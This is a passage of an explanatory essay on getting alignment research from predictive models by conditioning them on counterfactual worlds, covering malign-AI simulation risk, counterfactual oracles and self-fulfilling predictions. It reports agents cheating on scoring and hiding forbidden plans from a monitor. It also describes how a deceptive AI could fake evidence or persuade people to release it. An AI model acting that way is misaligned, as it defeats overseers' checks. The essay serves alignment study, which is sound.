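To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI systems write 30% of new technical papers in the halted world, and an AI-written paper is four times as likely as a human-written one to be as good as the operator requests. An AI then wrote about 63% of the papers that are good enough. If training had continued for some years, the figures might have been 60% and twenty times, and an AI would have written about 97% of them. The halt makes a human author more likely, but an operator who wants excellent research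 should still expect an AI to have written much of it.

An AI author isn't necessarily malign. Today's systems are far from the superintelligence that Hubinger and colleagues worry about most, and people have some experience of how they fail. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also existing systems, and a paper by a misaligned model could contain flaws that its readers miss. The predicted author could be the predictor itself, if the operator is using one of the models that remain available after the halt. Such a paper is also less useful, because if an existing model could write it, the operator could ask that model directly, without a story about a treaty.

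The operator could instead describe a stricter halt, in which governments also ban the use of existing models. The authors would then almost certainly be human, unless somebody broke the ban. The stricter premise is less likely, because many companies and governments now depend on these models. If one honest halt in ten included such a ban, the malign share would again be about 9%.

A complete ban would also remove the models that make research after 2026 more valuable than research after 2023. Researchers need to run them to learn how they fail. The operator could describe an exemption that lets licensed laboratories run existing models for study, but researchers with access to a capable model may also use it to write their papers. To make human authors likely again, the documents would have to include evidence about how people in that world write, such as journals that accept only work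 done under supervision without AI. Each of these rules is plausible on its own, but together they describe a much less likely world than one that has only stopped training new models.

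## Many more people working on alignment

An operator can also change the research effort and leave AI development alone. The premise can be as mild as one researcher having a good month, or as large as a hundred times as many people working on alignment. Nobody in the predicted world has to stop building AI, but because AI companies carry on as before, a larger field doesn't make it less likely that the predicted text was written by an AI.

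### One researcher's best days

In the mildest version, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that mimics one alignment researcher on a day when the researcher is in a good mood and slept well the night before. Researchers do far better work on their best days than on their worst, so the model could be much more productive than the person it mimics. It could suggest research directions, design experiments, criticize arguments and write code. They think a long string of someone's best days would be incredibly helpful, even if the model could do nothing more.

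The premise adds little risk if the model predicts each day separately. Suppose one day in ten is as good as the operator wants. With the invented baseline of 0.05% used in the earlier cases, the malign AI's share of the answers is then only about 0.5%. A single prompt describing thirty such days in a row would raise that share much more, because hardly anyone has a month like that.

A good night's sleep doesn't give the researcher knowledge they lack, so the gain is limited. A predicted researcher who faces a stream of questions meant for a language model might also realize that they are in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of running a company by simulating an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates, who might work out the same thing from the questions. Nobody knows how he would then behave.

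In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jose goes much further and suggests that a sufficiently powerful model could simulate a superhuman alignment researcher. No such person has ever existed, so the predictor could reasonably attribute the work to an AI, just as it would a superhuman chess game. Jose's ideas for weaker models include training a model on alignment writing and having it criticize proposals or expand a rough draft into a full post, neither of which needs an unusual premise.

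### Today's researchers on different problems

In July 2022, Jermyn proposed asking a model to predict the next five years of alignment research in a world where researchers spend more time on the most important parts of the problem. He thought such a mild change was unlikely to bring a deceptive AI into the prediction and could speed up progress significantly.

The operator has to know which parts are most important. Jermyn's answer was to let five years pass in the predicted world and then have the model write what the researchers there wish they had done. An operator who disagreed with the result could still learn where research plans tend to go wrong without trying them all.

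Redirecting people to alignment can have a large effect because the field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. The 2025 figures are based on an intuitive guess for each organization, informed by team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The technical list includes 50 people at the AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind.

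These figures may be too low. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising, and suggested that the true number could be 50% to 100% higher than the current count, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

Some topics have very few researchers. The three active organizations listed under agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason, have about eight in total. If 72 researchers moved there from other topics, agent foundations would grow tenfold while the whole field stayed the same size. A predictive model should assign that a much higher probability than a tenfold increase in the field. However, most of the 72 would have experience with language models rather than mathematical theory, so they would need time to learn.

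Hubinger and colleagues also suggest a narrower target, research on how to use predictive models safely. The operator would in effect ask the model what to condition it on. People are more likely to make progress on this than to solve alignment as a whole, so the model is less likely to predict that an AI wrote the research. If the predicted researchers concluded that nobody knows how to use these models safely, a careful laboratory that had spent heavily on the approach would have wasted some of its lead. Real research on the question also helps, because the more people work on it now, the more likely a model is to predict that they succeed.

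### A field ten or a hundred times larger

If the field has 600 technical researchers now, one ten times larger would have 6,000 and one a hundred times larger would have 60,000. A comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives rough figures for comparison, which the commenter got from ChatGPT with web search. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers, the physics laboratory CERN has about 15,000 collaborators worldwide, and the Apollo program employed about 400,000 people. By these figures, a tenfold alignment field would be about twice the size of the Human Genome Project, and a hundredfold field would be about four times the size of CERN's network and less than a sixth the size of Apollo.

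The analysis fits a growth rate of 21% a year to the number of technical researchers. At that rate, the field would take about 12 years to grow tenfold and 24 years to grow a hundredfold. The premise that the field is ten times larger today therefore describes a size it might reach in the late 2030s anyway.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* contains the closest published proposal, a prompt about global coordination on alignment. The prompt consists of fake press statements and articles, and the predictor has to infer why so many people joined the effort.

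The most ordinary explanation for a larger field is more funding. If each researcher costs $250,000 a year, 6,000 would cost $1.5 billion a year, which a government or a few rich donors could pay. A hundredfold increase, to 60,000 researchers, would cost $15 billion a year and would probably require widespread public alarm. The predictor might then infer that a serious AI incident had caused the alarm, and such an incident would be some evidence that a dangerous system exists.

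A large safety field is also a sign of advanced AI. The number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while AI systems became much more capable. If a predictor has learned this association and is asked about a world with more alignment researchers, it may describe one that also has more powerful AI. Asking about a ban or a halt does not have this problem, since either suggests weaker AI.

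The date of the expansion also matters, because 5,400 people who joined the field last month would have barely begun to read the literature. As with a halt, the operator has to set the expansion several years in the past or ask about research several years from now.

Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1% to an alignment field ten times as large and 0.05% to one a hundred times as large. With the same invented baseline, the malign share is about 5% in the first case and 50% in the second.

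### What the extra people would add

Economists often assume that research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, written λ:

output per year = *A* × *N*^λ

Here *N* is the number of researchers and *A* covers everything else that affects their productivity. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. If λ is less than 1, each additional researcher adds less than the one before, mainly because people duplicate each other's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

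| Size of the field | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 1.8 times the output | 3.2 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 100 times larger | 3.2 times the output | 10 | 32 | 100 |

At λ = 0.5, the hundredfold field produces ten times as much research a year as today's field but only about three times as much as the tenfold field. In the example above, the malign share rises from 5% to 50% between the tenfold and hundredfold fields.

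λ is hard to estimate for alignment because there is no good measure of the field's output. Counting papers would give a minor benchmark the same weight as a major theoretical result. The growth from 300 to 600 researchers would be a natural experiment if anyone could measure how much the field's output has increased.

Experiments with AI agents show how duplication can arise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents invent training methods to make language models safer. One target was sycophancy, where a model abandons the truth to agree with a user. Of the agents' methods for reducing it, 98% had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known 2023 paper. Human researchers who have all read the same papers may also choose similar approaches, although their backgrounds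 are more varied than those of copies of one model.

The formula also describes the output of a whole field, whereas a predictor writes one document at a time. A field of 60,000 might publish tens of thousands of papers a year, but the operator has to generate each one. The benefit to a single answer depends on how much better the field's best paper becomes. Suppose each researcher writes one paper and quality follows a normal distribution. The best of 600 papers is then about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, the best of 6,000 about 3.7, and the best of 60,000 about 4.3. Each tenfold increase adds only about 0.6 standard deviations, and this assumes the newcomers are as good as the people already there.

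### Work that has to happen in sequence

More people can't speed up steps that depend on one another. If ten experiments take a month each and every one relies on the result of the last, they take ten months however many people work in the field. Suppose a fifth of a project has to happen in sequence and the rest can be divided perfectly among the people working on it. Ten times as many people would finish it about 3.6 times sooner, and a hundred times as many about 4.8 times sooner. Adding even more people could never make it more than five times faster.

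Lucassen and Hubinger, in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, therefore distinguish between too little total research and too little uninterrupted time. A larger field helps with the first, while a ban or long halt helps with both. Which premise is more useful depends on whether alignment is a broad problem with many independent parts or a deep one needing a long chain of discoveries. Jermyn expected his five-year predictions to work well for a broad problem and thought a deep one would be much harder.

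Experiments on advanced AI may need more sequential time in future. Chen and colleagues trained their models for about 30 minutes per attempt, so their agents could try hundreds of ideas. The team expects some harder failures to appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and measuring those reliably could take many long runs.

### The capability elicitation frontier

As with the extra centuries in Patient Research, describing a larger field in the premise can't draw out ability that the model lacks. If the best paper a model can write is as good as the best work of a field ten times the current size, describing a field a hundred times the current size adds simulation risk without improving the paper.

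Hubinger and colleagues say the ideal is to ask for work exactly as good as the model can produce, a point they call the capability elicitation frontier. Asking for less wastes some of the model's ability. Asking for a full solution to alignment from a model that can't write one goes above the frontier, even though the request might bring out the model's best attempt.

The operator can find the frontier by trying premises in order, from most to least likely, until the quality stops improving, as described for Patient Research. For example, if reviewers score papers out of 100 and give 50 to work from today's field, 56 to work from a redirected field, and 61 to work from either a tenfold or a hundredfold field, the operator should use the tenfold field. With this order, the operator also reads the safest answers first.

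The procedure depends on reviewers recognizing better research, which they may not be able to do, since even experts can miss a subtle error in an alignment paper. A sudden improvement far down the list could mean that the model is predicting better human researchers, or that it has begun to predict an AI, whose paper could be more impressive and less trustworthy. One precaution would be to measure the model's ability on mathematics or programming problems with known answers and assume that its alignment research levels off at about the same point, though it might not.

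The frontier moves as models improve, and Hubinger and colleagues don't think premises about people can keep up with it indefinitely. They hope to reach what they call the "max human" level, which covers anything a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If asked for anything beyond that, the model will almost certainly predict an AI. Positing an alignment field a hundred times larger is one way to approach this limit, but it can't take the operator past it.

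### Many samples in place of a large field

An operator can also imitate a larger field by generating many separate predictions. The model could predict next year's research a hundred times, with researchers concentrating on a different part of alignment each time, so each premise is fairly ordinary. Hubinger and colleagues favor this approach where the work can be divided, because each prediction covers only a short period, which leaves little time for somebody to build a malign AI.

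The 63% chance given earlier, of at least one malign answer in a hundred independent samples with a 1% risk each, comes from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the risk per sample and *n* is the number of samples. The chance passes one half at 69 samples.

If the samples share the risk entirely, the chance stays at 1%. Real cases may fall in between. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that every sample is malign, and otherwise each has an independent 0.5% chance of being malign. A hundred samples would then include at least one malign answer about 40% of the time.

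Taking separate samples is still safer than asking for one answer from a very large field. With a baseline of 0.05% and no unusual premise, a hundred independent samples have about a 4.9% chance of including a malign answer, compared with 50% for one answer from the hundredfold field. The true figure for the samples would be somewhat higher, because somebody might build a malign AI during the predicted year.

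However, the researchers in one sample can't read what those in another have written. Chen and colleagues tested something similar by removing the forum where five agents working on sycophancy shared their results. The agents' best method closed 23.3% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one with the forum, and 17.1% without it. Each condition was run only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect carries over to predicted researchers, a hundred isolated samples would duplicate more work than a field of the same total size whose members talk to each other.

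The obvious remedy is to put the results of one sample into the prompt for the next, but each round makes the premise less likely. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% probability to a year of new research already existing today, and 0.01% to two years of it. The malign share is then about 5% after one round and 83% after two. Hubinger and colleagues add that training the model on the combined results would also be risky, because it would learn from AI-written text.

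The operator can still use one answer to choose the next question. If a sample shows that some approach fails, the next prompt can describe researchers who work on something else, without mentioning the earlier result. For work that can't be split across predictions, Lucassen and Hubinger recommend fitting as much as possible into each prediction and stopping before it becomes too likely that someone in the predicted world builds a malign AI.

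Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model could also help divide the problem, by predicting a paper that proposes a promising way to break alignment into parts. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* finds that, if the parts are independent, asking the model for all of them is safer than asking only for the hardest and doing the rest in the real world. Suppose that people would succeed at the easy part 90% of the time and at the hard part 10% of the time. With a baseline of 0.05%, asking the model for both parts gives about a 99.4% chance of a safe and complete result. Asking only for the hard part gives about 90%, because the operator may fail at the easy one. The calculation optimistically assumes that an answer from a world without a malign AI always works.

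### Do such premises improve the answer?

The early evidence is thin. The main example is the 2023 "ARC Technical Report" heading, which led text-davinci-003 to generate text claiming a full solution to alignment. Hubinger and colleagues ran the model at temperature zero, so it always chose the most likely next token, and reported their first attempt. The same prompt did not seem to work on the original davinci model, which had only been trained to predict text. Since that model was closer to a pure predictor, its failure weakens the idea that the prompt worked simply by describing a better research group. The later model may have responded because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions.

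The answer to the ARC prompt included a promise of principles and strategies, but any confident, mediocre report might include one too. A useful test would have reviewers score the content without knowing which prompt produced it.

A prompt that tells a chatbot it is an expert is a small version of the same premise. It can help only if the model would otherwise write like someone less capable. Early models that just continued text had this problem, because most text on the internet is not by experts. Developers now train chatbots to give good answers by default, so an expert label adds less and might change only the tone. The same may be true of a prompt that describes a whole field of experts.

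### AI systems doing the research themselves

The operator could also have AI systems work on alignment as themselves, instead of having a model predict people doing that work. This doesn't require imagining a different present, so it avoids any simulation risk that such a premise would add. The AI systems may still be untrustworthy, but people can watch them work and test what they produce.

Chen and colleagues tested this approach in detail. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, ten known failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The agents worked on small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature, and then five others spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods.

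Each method received a score on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

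For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the target behavior in almost all of the longer test conversations, where another AI tried to provoke that behavior.

For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same benchmarks. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

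The comparison favors the agents because they could see their scores and revise their methods, while each researcher submitted an idea once and never learned how it did. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, though a second attempt might have changed that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct and that researchers at leading companies might have had stronger ideas.

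Another of their experiments compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. For problems like these, the ideas a model predicts a larger field would have might add little to what agents can already find.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but some had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. The researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

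They also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment test covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This suggests a model can help align a somewhat stronger successor, at least on failures people already know how to measure.

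Many alignment problems have no such measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could go wrong even if no agent sabotages it. Alignment research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so the results may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a model was aligned when it wasn't.

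Predicted human research has much the same weakness. The operator has to judge a paper on an open-ended question, and the predictor may have made mistakes that a real researcher would not. The thousands of people who reviewed the paper exist only in the premise, so their review can't replace a real one. For problems with good benchmarks, the direct approach looks better, because people can run the method and see whether it works.

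The success of these agents also makes the larger-field premise harder to use. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so one researcher's pay would cover about 37 agents. If alignment research received ten times as much money, a well-informed predictor would expect much of it to go to AI systems. An operator who wants human authors would have to add evidence that the new researchers worked without AI. Because agents are so cheap, tenfold growth without them is much less likely than tenfold growth of any kind.

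## A present in which nobody uses the predictor's answer

Researchers in a larger alignment field, and people in most of the other worlds described so far, would probably have their own predictive models and might act on the predictions. If the operator's predictor takes this into account, its answer becomes one of the causes of the events it predicts, and it may favor self-fulfilling answers.

One proposed remedy is to use a premise in which the people being predicted discard the answer without reading it. This premise doesn't give them more time or more colleagues, so an operator would combine it with one that does.

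### Predictions that make themselves true

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the price of a stock a year from now. If people trade on its predictions, a predicted fall leads them to sell, and the price falls. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that a highly trusted model could just as well predict a rise, because people would then buy. Either prediction comes true once people have acted on it, so facts about the company can't determine which one the model should give.

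Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after they make it. A question can have several fixed points. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines investors reading an AI's estimate of a startup's chance of success, where an estimate of either 10% or 90% would prove correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose freely among such answers.

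A model that aims for accuracy has a reason to choose the outcome that is easiest to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that dead humans are easier to predict than live ones. People wouldn't knowingly carry out a disastrous plan, but their unwillingness only pushes the model towards outcomes that look good to its readers. Some visibly bad outcomes can still happen. If the model predicts that a stock's price will fall, each shareholder is better off selling, even though all would prefer a rise.

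Ordinary training doesn't determine whether a model will behave like this. The model's predictions never influenced the historical text it learned from, so a model that accounts for its own influence scores the same in training as one that ignores it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes one way the problem could arise without anyone training for it, in which the model searches through possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score.

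A similar problem arises if an operator asks what paper a research group will publish next year, and the group in the predicted world asks the same predictor and publishes its answer. Almost any plausible paper would then be a correct prediction, even if the group could not have discovered its results on its own.

### A rule for ignoring the answer

The operator could describe a world where people have powerful predictors and ignore them. Hubinger and colleagues consider this suspicious, because people are unlikely to ignore something so useful, and a deceptive AI that has already taken over would explain it. If there is a 0.1% chance that people ignore their predictors without a malign AI, and the invented baseline is still 0.05%, the formula used for the published alignment solution gives a malign share of about a third.

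Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people could instead commit in advance to let a random device, ideally one based on quantum physics, decide whether they use the prediction. For example, the device might pick a number from 1 to 1,000 before anyone reads the prediction, and people would discard the prediction if it picks 1,000. The operator then asks the predictor about the case where the device picked 1,000. People in that case have an ordinary reason to ignore the answer, since they are following their own rule. Hubinger and colleagues add that the predictor should have information that the operator has made the same commitment, or was at least willing to, so that the rule doesn't seem strange.

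### The counterfactual oracle

This idea is closely related to the counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Unlike a pure predictor, their oracle pursues a reward. They make the pessimistic assumption that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Their design works as follows:

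1. The operator asks about a quantity *F*, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle answers with a number *o*.
2. With some small probability, a random event *E* occurs, which they call an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and gives the oracle a score, *S*(*F*, *o*).

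The reward is therefore:

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I* is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. *S* has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. If *F* has an average of *μ* and a variance of *σ*² in the cases with an erasure, the oracle's expected reward is:

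P(*E*) × (−*σ*² − (*μ* − *o*)²)

The oracle can't affect P(*E*) or *σ*², so it does best by answering *μ*. Nobody reads an erased answer, so *μ* doesn't depend on *o*, and the oracle no longer has several self-fulfilling answers to choose from. It gets no reward for persuading people to release it, because people only read answers that aren't rewarded. The best answer is the same whether erasures happen one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

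Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. After an erasure, each company earned a fixed amount. Otherwise, it earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. The network's error fell to zero only in rounds with an erasure. For a company with a fixed amount of 6, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. The self-fulfilling prediction would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

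An operator with a language model would describe the erasure in a prompt and wouldn't need to give rewards. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar change to the oracle, so that erasures happen only in the imagined world it uses for planning and people don't have to discard real answers. This also avoids the original training process, which Rubi and Johannes describe as slow and expensive because the oracle learns only from erased answers. But a prompt works only if the model's predictions follow the premise, whereas the reward directly favors answering as if nobody will read the answer.

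### Why a rare result can be innocent

A truly random device picking 1,000 is as improbable as people ignoring their predictors, given the invented 0.1% chance of that, but unlike that event, it doesn't change the share of worlds with a malign AI. Out of two million worlds with a baseline of 0.05%, 1,000 contain a malign AI and 1,999,000 don't. The device picks 1,000 in about one of the malign worlds and 1,999 of the others, so the malign share among these 2,000 worlds is still 0.05%.

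In general, if the result has the same probability *r* with and without a malign AI, *r* cancels out:

*mr* / (*mr* + (1 − *m*)*r*) = *m*

A malign AI can't make a truly random device more likely to pick 1,000, so the result is no evidence that such an AI exists.

With this rule, we still have to assume that people set up the device and then obey it, even when the answer might be valuable. If only one group in ten would do this without a malign AI, and a malign AI could always fake it, the malign share rises to about 0.5% before the device picks a number.

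### Rigged devices and faked reports

The predictor's evidence that the device is random would be something like a laboratory's log or a manufacturer's certificate. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a deceptive AI might have hacked the device, or tricked people into trusting one that was never random. It could also fake the log without touching the device. An AI has a motive to do this if it expects operators to look for research by asking about the case where the answer is discarded.

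The table shows how much this matters with the baseline of 0.05%, assuming that the AI controls the reported result in some of the malign worlds and the device works normally in the rest.

| Malign worlds where the AI controls the result | Malign share if people discard 1 answer in 10 | Malign share if people discard 1 answer in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1% | about 0.05% | about 0.5% |
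| 10% | about 0.1% | about 5% |
| all | about 0.5% | about 33% |

If the AI always controls the result, the device is no better than a plain report that people ignored their predictors. A result that comes up more often is much safer, so an operator should describe people who discard one answer in ten, as long as it is believable that they would give up that many. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that in practice this sort of conditional still raises the predictor's estimate of the chance that a hidden deceptive AI exists.

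People can defeat the rule without any help from an AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes think operators probably would ask again, perhaps in different words. The rule therefore has to cover every version of the question, which makes it harder to follow and makes people less likely to adopt it.

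### Other predictors in the same world

Discarding one predictor's answer doesn't stop people from reading another's. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices on the assumption that nobody will see its answer but people will see the other oracle's.

In the example of the fictional company with a fixed profit of 6, suppose investors react to either oracle as they did in the experiment. If the first oracle predicts 6, the second predicts 7.8, because it expects investors to read the first. The first would then have to predict about 8.9, the second about 9.5, and so on up to 10.5. The two oracles agree only at 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that the erasures were supposed to prevent.

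The operator could go further and describe a world where the predictor doesn't exist. But people there would still want answers, and Rubi and Johannes expect them to build another oracle and consult it instead. They suggest replacing the predictor with a much simpler oracle that gives fixed probabilities. People could then consult that one, and its answers wouldn't depend on anyone else's predictions, although somebody would still have to choose the probabilities.

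Removing the predictor from the predicted world may not prevent self-fulfilling answers either. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the predictor could expect similarly trained models to give much the same answers as it does, and so choose an answer that would be self-fulfilling for all of them. A model might also treat its own existence as a fixed fact, as with the machine learning ban. They think this could be acceptable if the resulting answers would be self-fulfilling only in other worlds, but it could be quite dangerous if the model found answers that make themselves true in many worlds, including ours.

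### Suspicions of a simulation

The predicted people might also notice the coincidence. In reality the device picks 1,000 only one time in a thousand, but in a prediction made under this premise it always does. If a researcher there initially sees a 1% chance of living in such a prediction, that estimate should rise to about 91% after the device picks 1,000. If the rule instead discards one answer in ten, the estimate should rise to only about 9%.

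Some people in our world already think they live in a simulation, so it isn't a problem in itself if the predicted people think so too. Hubinger and colleagues worry that strong evidence of being in a simulation could make the predicted people behave differently from real ones. For example, a researcher who concluded that someone outside the simulation was reading might stop working on the paper and write a message to the reader.

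The predictor may have the same suspicion about its own data, a problem Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture. A future malign AI could run many simulations of the predictor to influence it, so the predictor might assign a substantial probability to being in one of them. It might then predict that the simulated world will suddenly change because whoever runs it intervenes. A lucky number from a random device would raise the probability it assigns to being simulated, because such a convenient event is more likely in a simulation.

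True randomness doesn't protect against this, since whoever runs the simulation can set the device to any number. The probability of a safe premise therefore has a second lower limit, which is the probability the predictor assigns to being in a simulation. Moving the premise into the past lowers the baseline probability of a malign AI but not of a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any conditional can solve the problem. They would prefer a predictor that treats its camera as one particular physical process and never considers simulated alternatives, but confirming that a model works this way would probably require tools for inspecting its internals.

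### Is an unread answer any use?

Heitzig objects that a prediction made on the assumption that nobody reads it describes the wrong world as soon as somebody does. The fictional company's investors, for example, read a forecast of 6 and then see a profit of 7.8. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values, chosen by a rule that leaves the oracle no discretion. For simple questions about probabilities, under a mild assumption, the rule gives the range from the forecast that assumes no announcement to the self-fulfilling forecast. Similar reasoning would give a range of 6 to 10.5 for the company's profit.

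*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) instead holds constant whatever connects the forecast to the outcome. If a forecast affects profits only through investment, for example, the operator can ask what the profit would be at a stated level of investment, so that the forecast no longer affects the answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose changing the training so that the predictor never receives a reward for the effects of its predictions. Separate code that people can audit decides which answers to release. Their safety argument depends on assumptions about training that nobody has yet tested on a full system.

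Heitzig's objection matters less for alignment research than for forecasts. A valid proof written in a world where nobody read the predictor's answer is still valid when someone reads the proof in our world. Advice about our own situation may not carry over. Rubi and Johannes expect a world without AI to produce useful alignment research but not good policies for delaying advanced AI.

### No powerful AI at all

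Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about conditioning on people ignoring the model's output. The discard rule deals with the direct effects of one answer, but the answer can still matter indirectly if any other AI in the predicted world tries to predict it. They conclude that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AI systems. This is stricter than excluding only malign AI, because even a harmless predictor can bring back self-fulfilling predictions.

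Of the earlier premises, the machine learning ban and the most destructive shocks come closest to a world without powerful AI. If an operator managed to describe such a world, the random device would be unnecessary, because nobody there would have a predictor.

Rubi and Johannes also think that oracles must be impossible in the predicted world, but they find it hard to say what counts as an oracle. Automated systems already make predictions that can be self-fulfilling, as in a stock market flash crash, and people can inflate an asset bubble without any machine. They also don't know how to train an oracle to predict such a world. Developers can hide a random sample of answers and score them later, but they can't make a random sample of questions play out in a world where nobody can build an oracle.

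## Training the predictor on data from the other present

In most of the cases so far, the operator gives a trained predictor a premise, such as a world without AI, that conflicts with what it has learned. A developer could instead change the training data beforehand so that the premise is no longer surprising, either by removing text that makes it implausible or by adding documents that support it.

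Hubinger and colleagues suggest deleting text that contradicts a premise about the present from the training data when the premise would otherwise be very improbable. For example, to get predictions about a world that halted AI in 2020, a developer could keep the alignment papers from before the halt and remove all later text that mentions newer AI systems.

This could help because the formula gives the malign AI a smaller share when the halt is more probable. With the usual invented baseline of 0.05%, raising the probability of the halt from 0.05% to 50% lowers the share from about 50% to about 0.1%.

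### What a filter leaves behind

A language model's training data reflects how the data was filtered, so the model can learn the filter as well as the world. Hubinger and colleagues warn that deleting data works only if the model doesn't just start predicting the filtering process. Suppose a developer removes every mention of recent AI from text written up to 2026. The remaining text still contains reports of soaring sales at graphics chip companies, local disputes over enormous data centers, and teachers complaining that homework no longer shows what their students can do. A capable predictor could reasonably infer from these reports that someone had filtered the text.

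Predicting a world with an edited record would defeat the purpose, even if the predictor never mentioned modern AI. In such a world, AI systems exist and write research papers, which pass the filter as long as they don't mention recent AI. The operator could then receive a prediction of an AI's work with nothing in it to show that an AI wrote it.

Ending the data at a fixed date leaves fewer clues than removing one subject, because everything later disappears. It also moves the baseline back in time, as a premise set in 2000 does. Suppose a predictor trained only on text from before 2000 gives a one-in-a-million chance that a malign AI existed by then. A premise with a probability of 0.05% would have a malign share of about 0.2%, instead of 50%. The operator would still have to describe a ban on machine learning, since the predictor might otherwise expect people to develop it by 2026. But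 the ban would no longer contradict the training data.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that giving up recent data could make a model much less competitive. Developers would have less text to train on, and operators could use fewer premises. As one remedy, they suggest using text available now to build a dataset large and rich enough to train good models well into the future.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

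Researchers have since trained several language models on text from before a much earlier date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

To test how the model handled later events, the researchers gave it nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from a New York Times feature on historical anniversaries. They measured how surprising each description was, meaning how low a probability the model gave to its wording. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

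In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They tested several historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, measuring surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns text a lower probability. The historical models' surprisal rose for events from around their cutoff dates onward, while that of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed about the same throughout.

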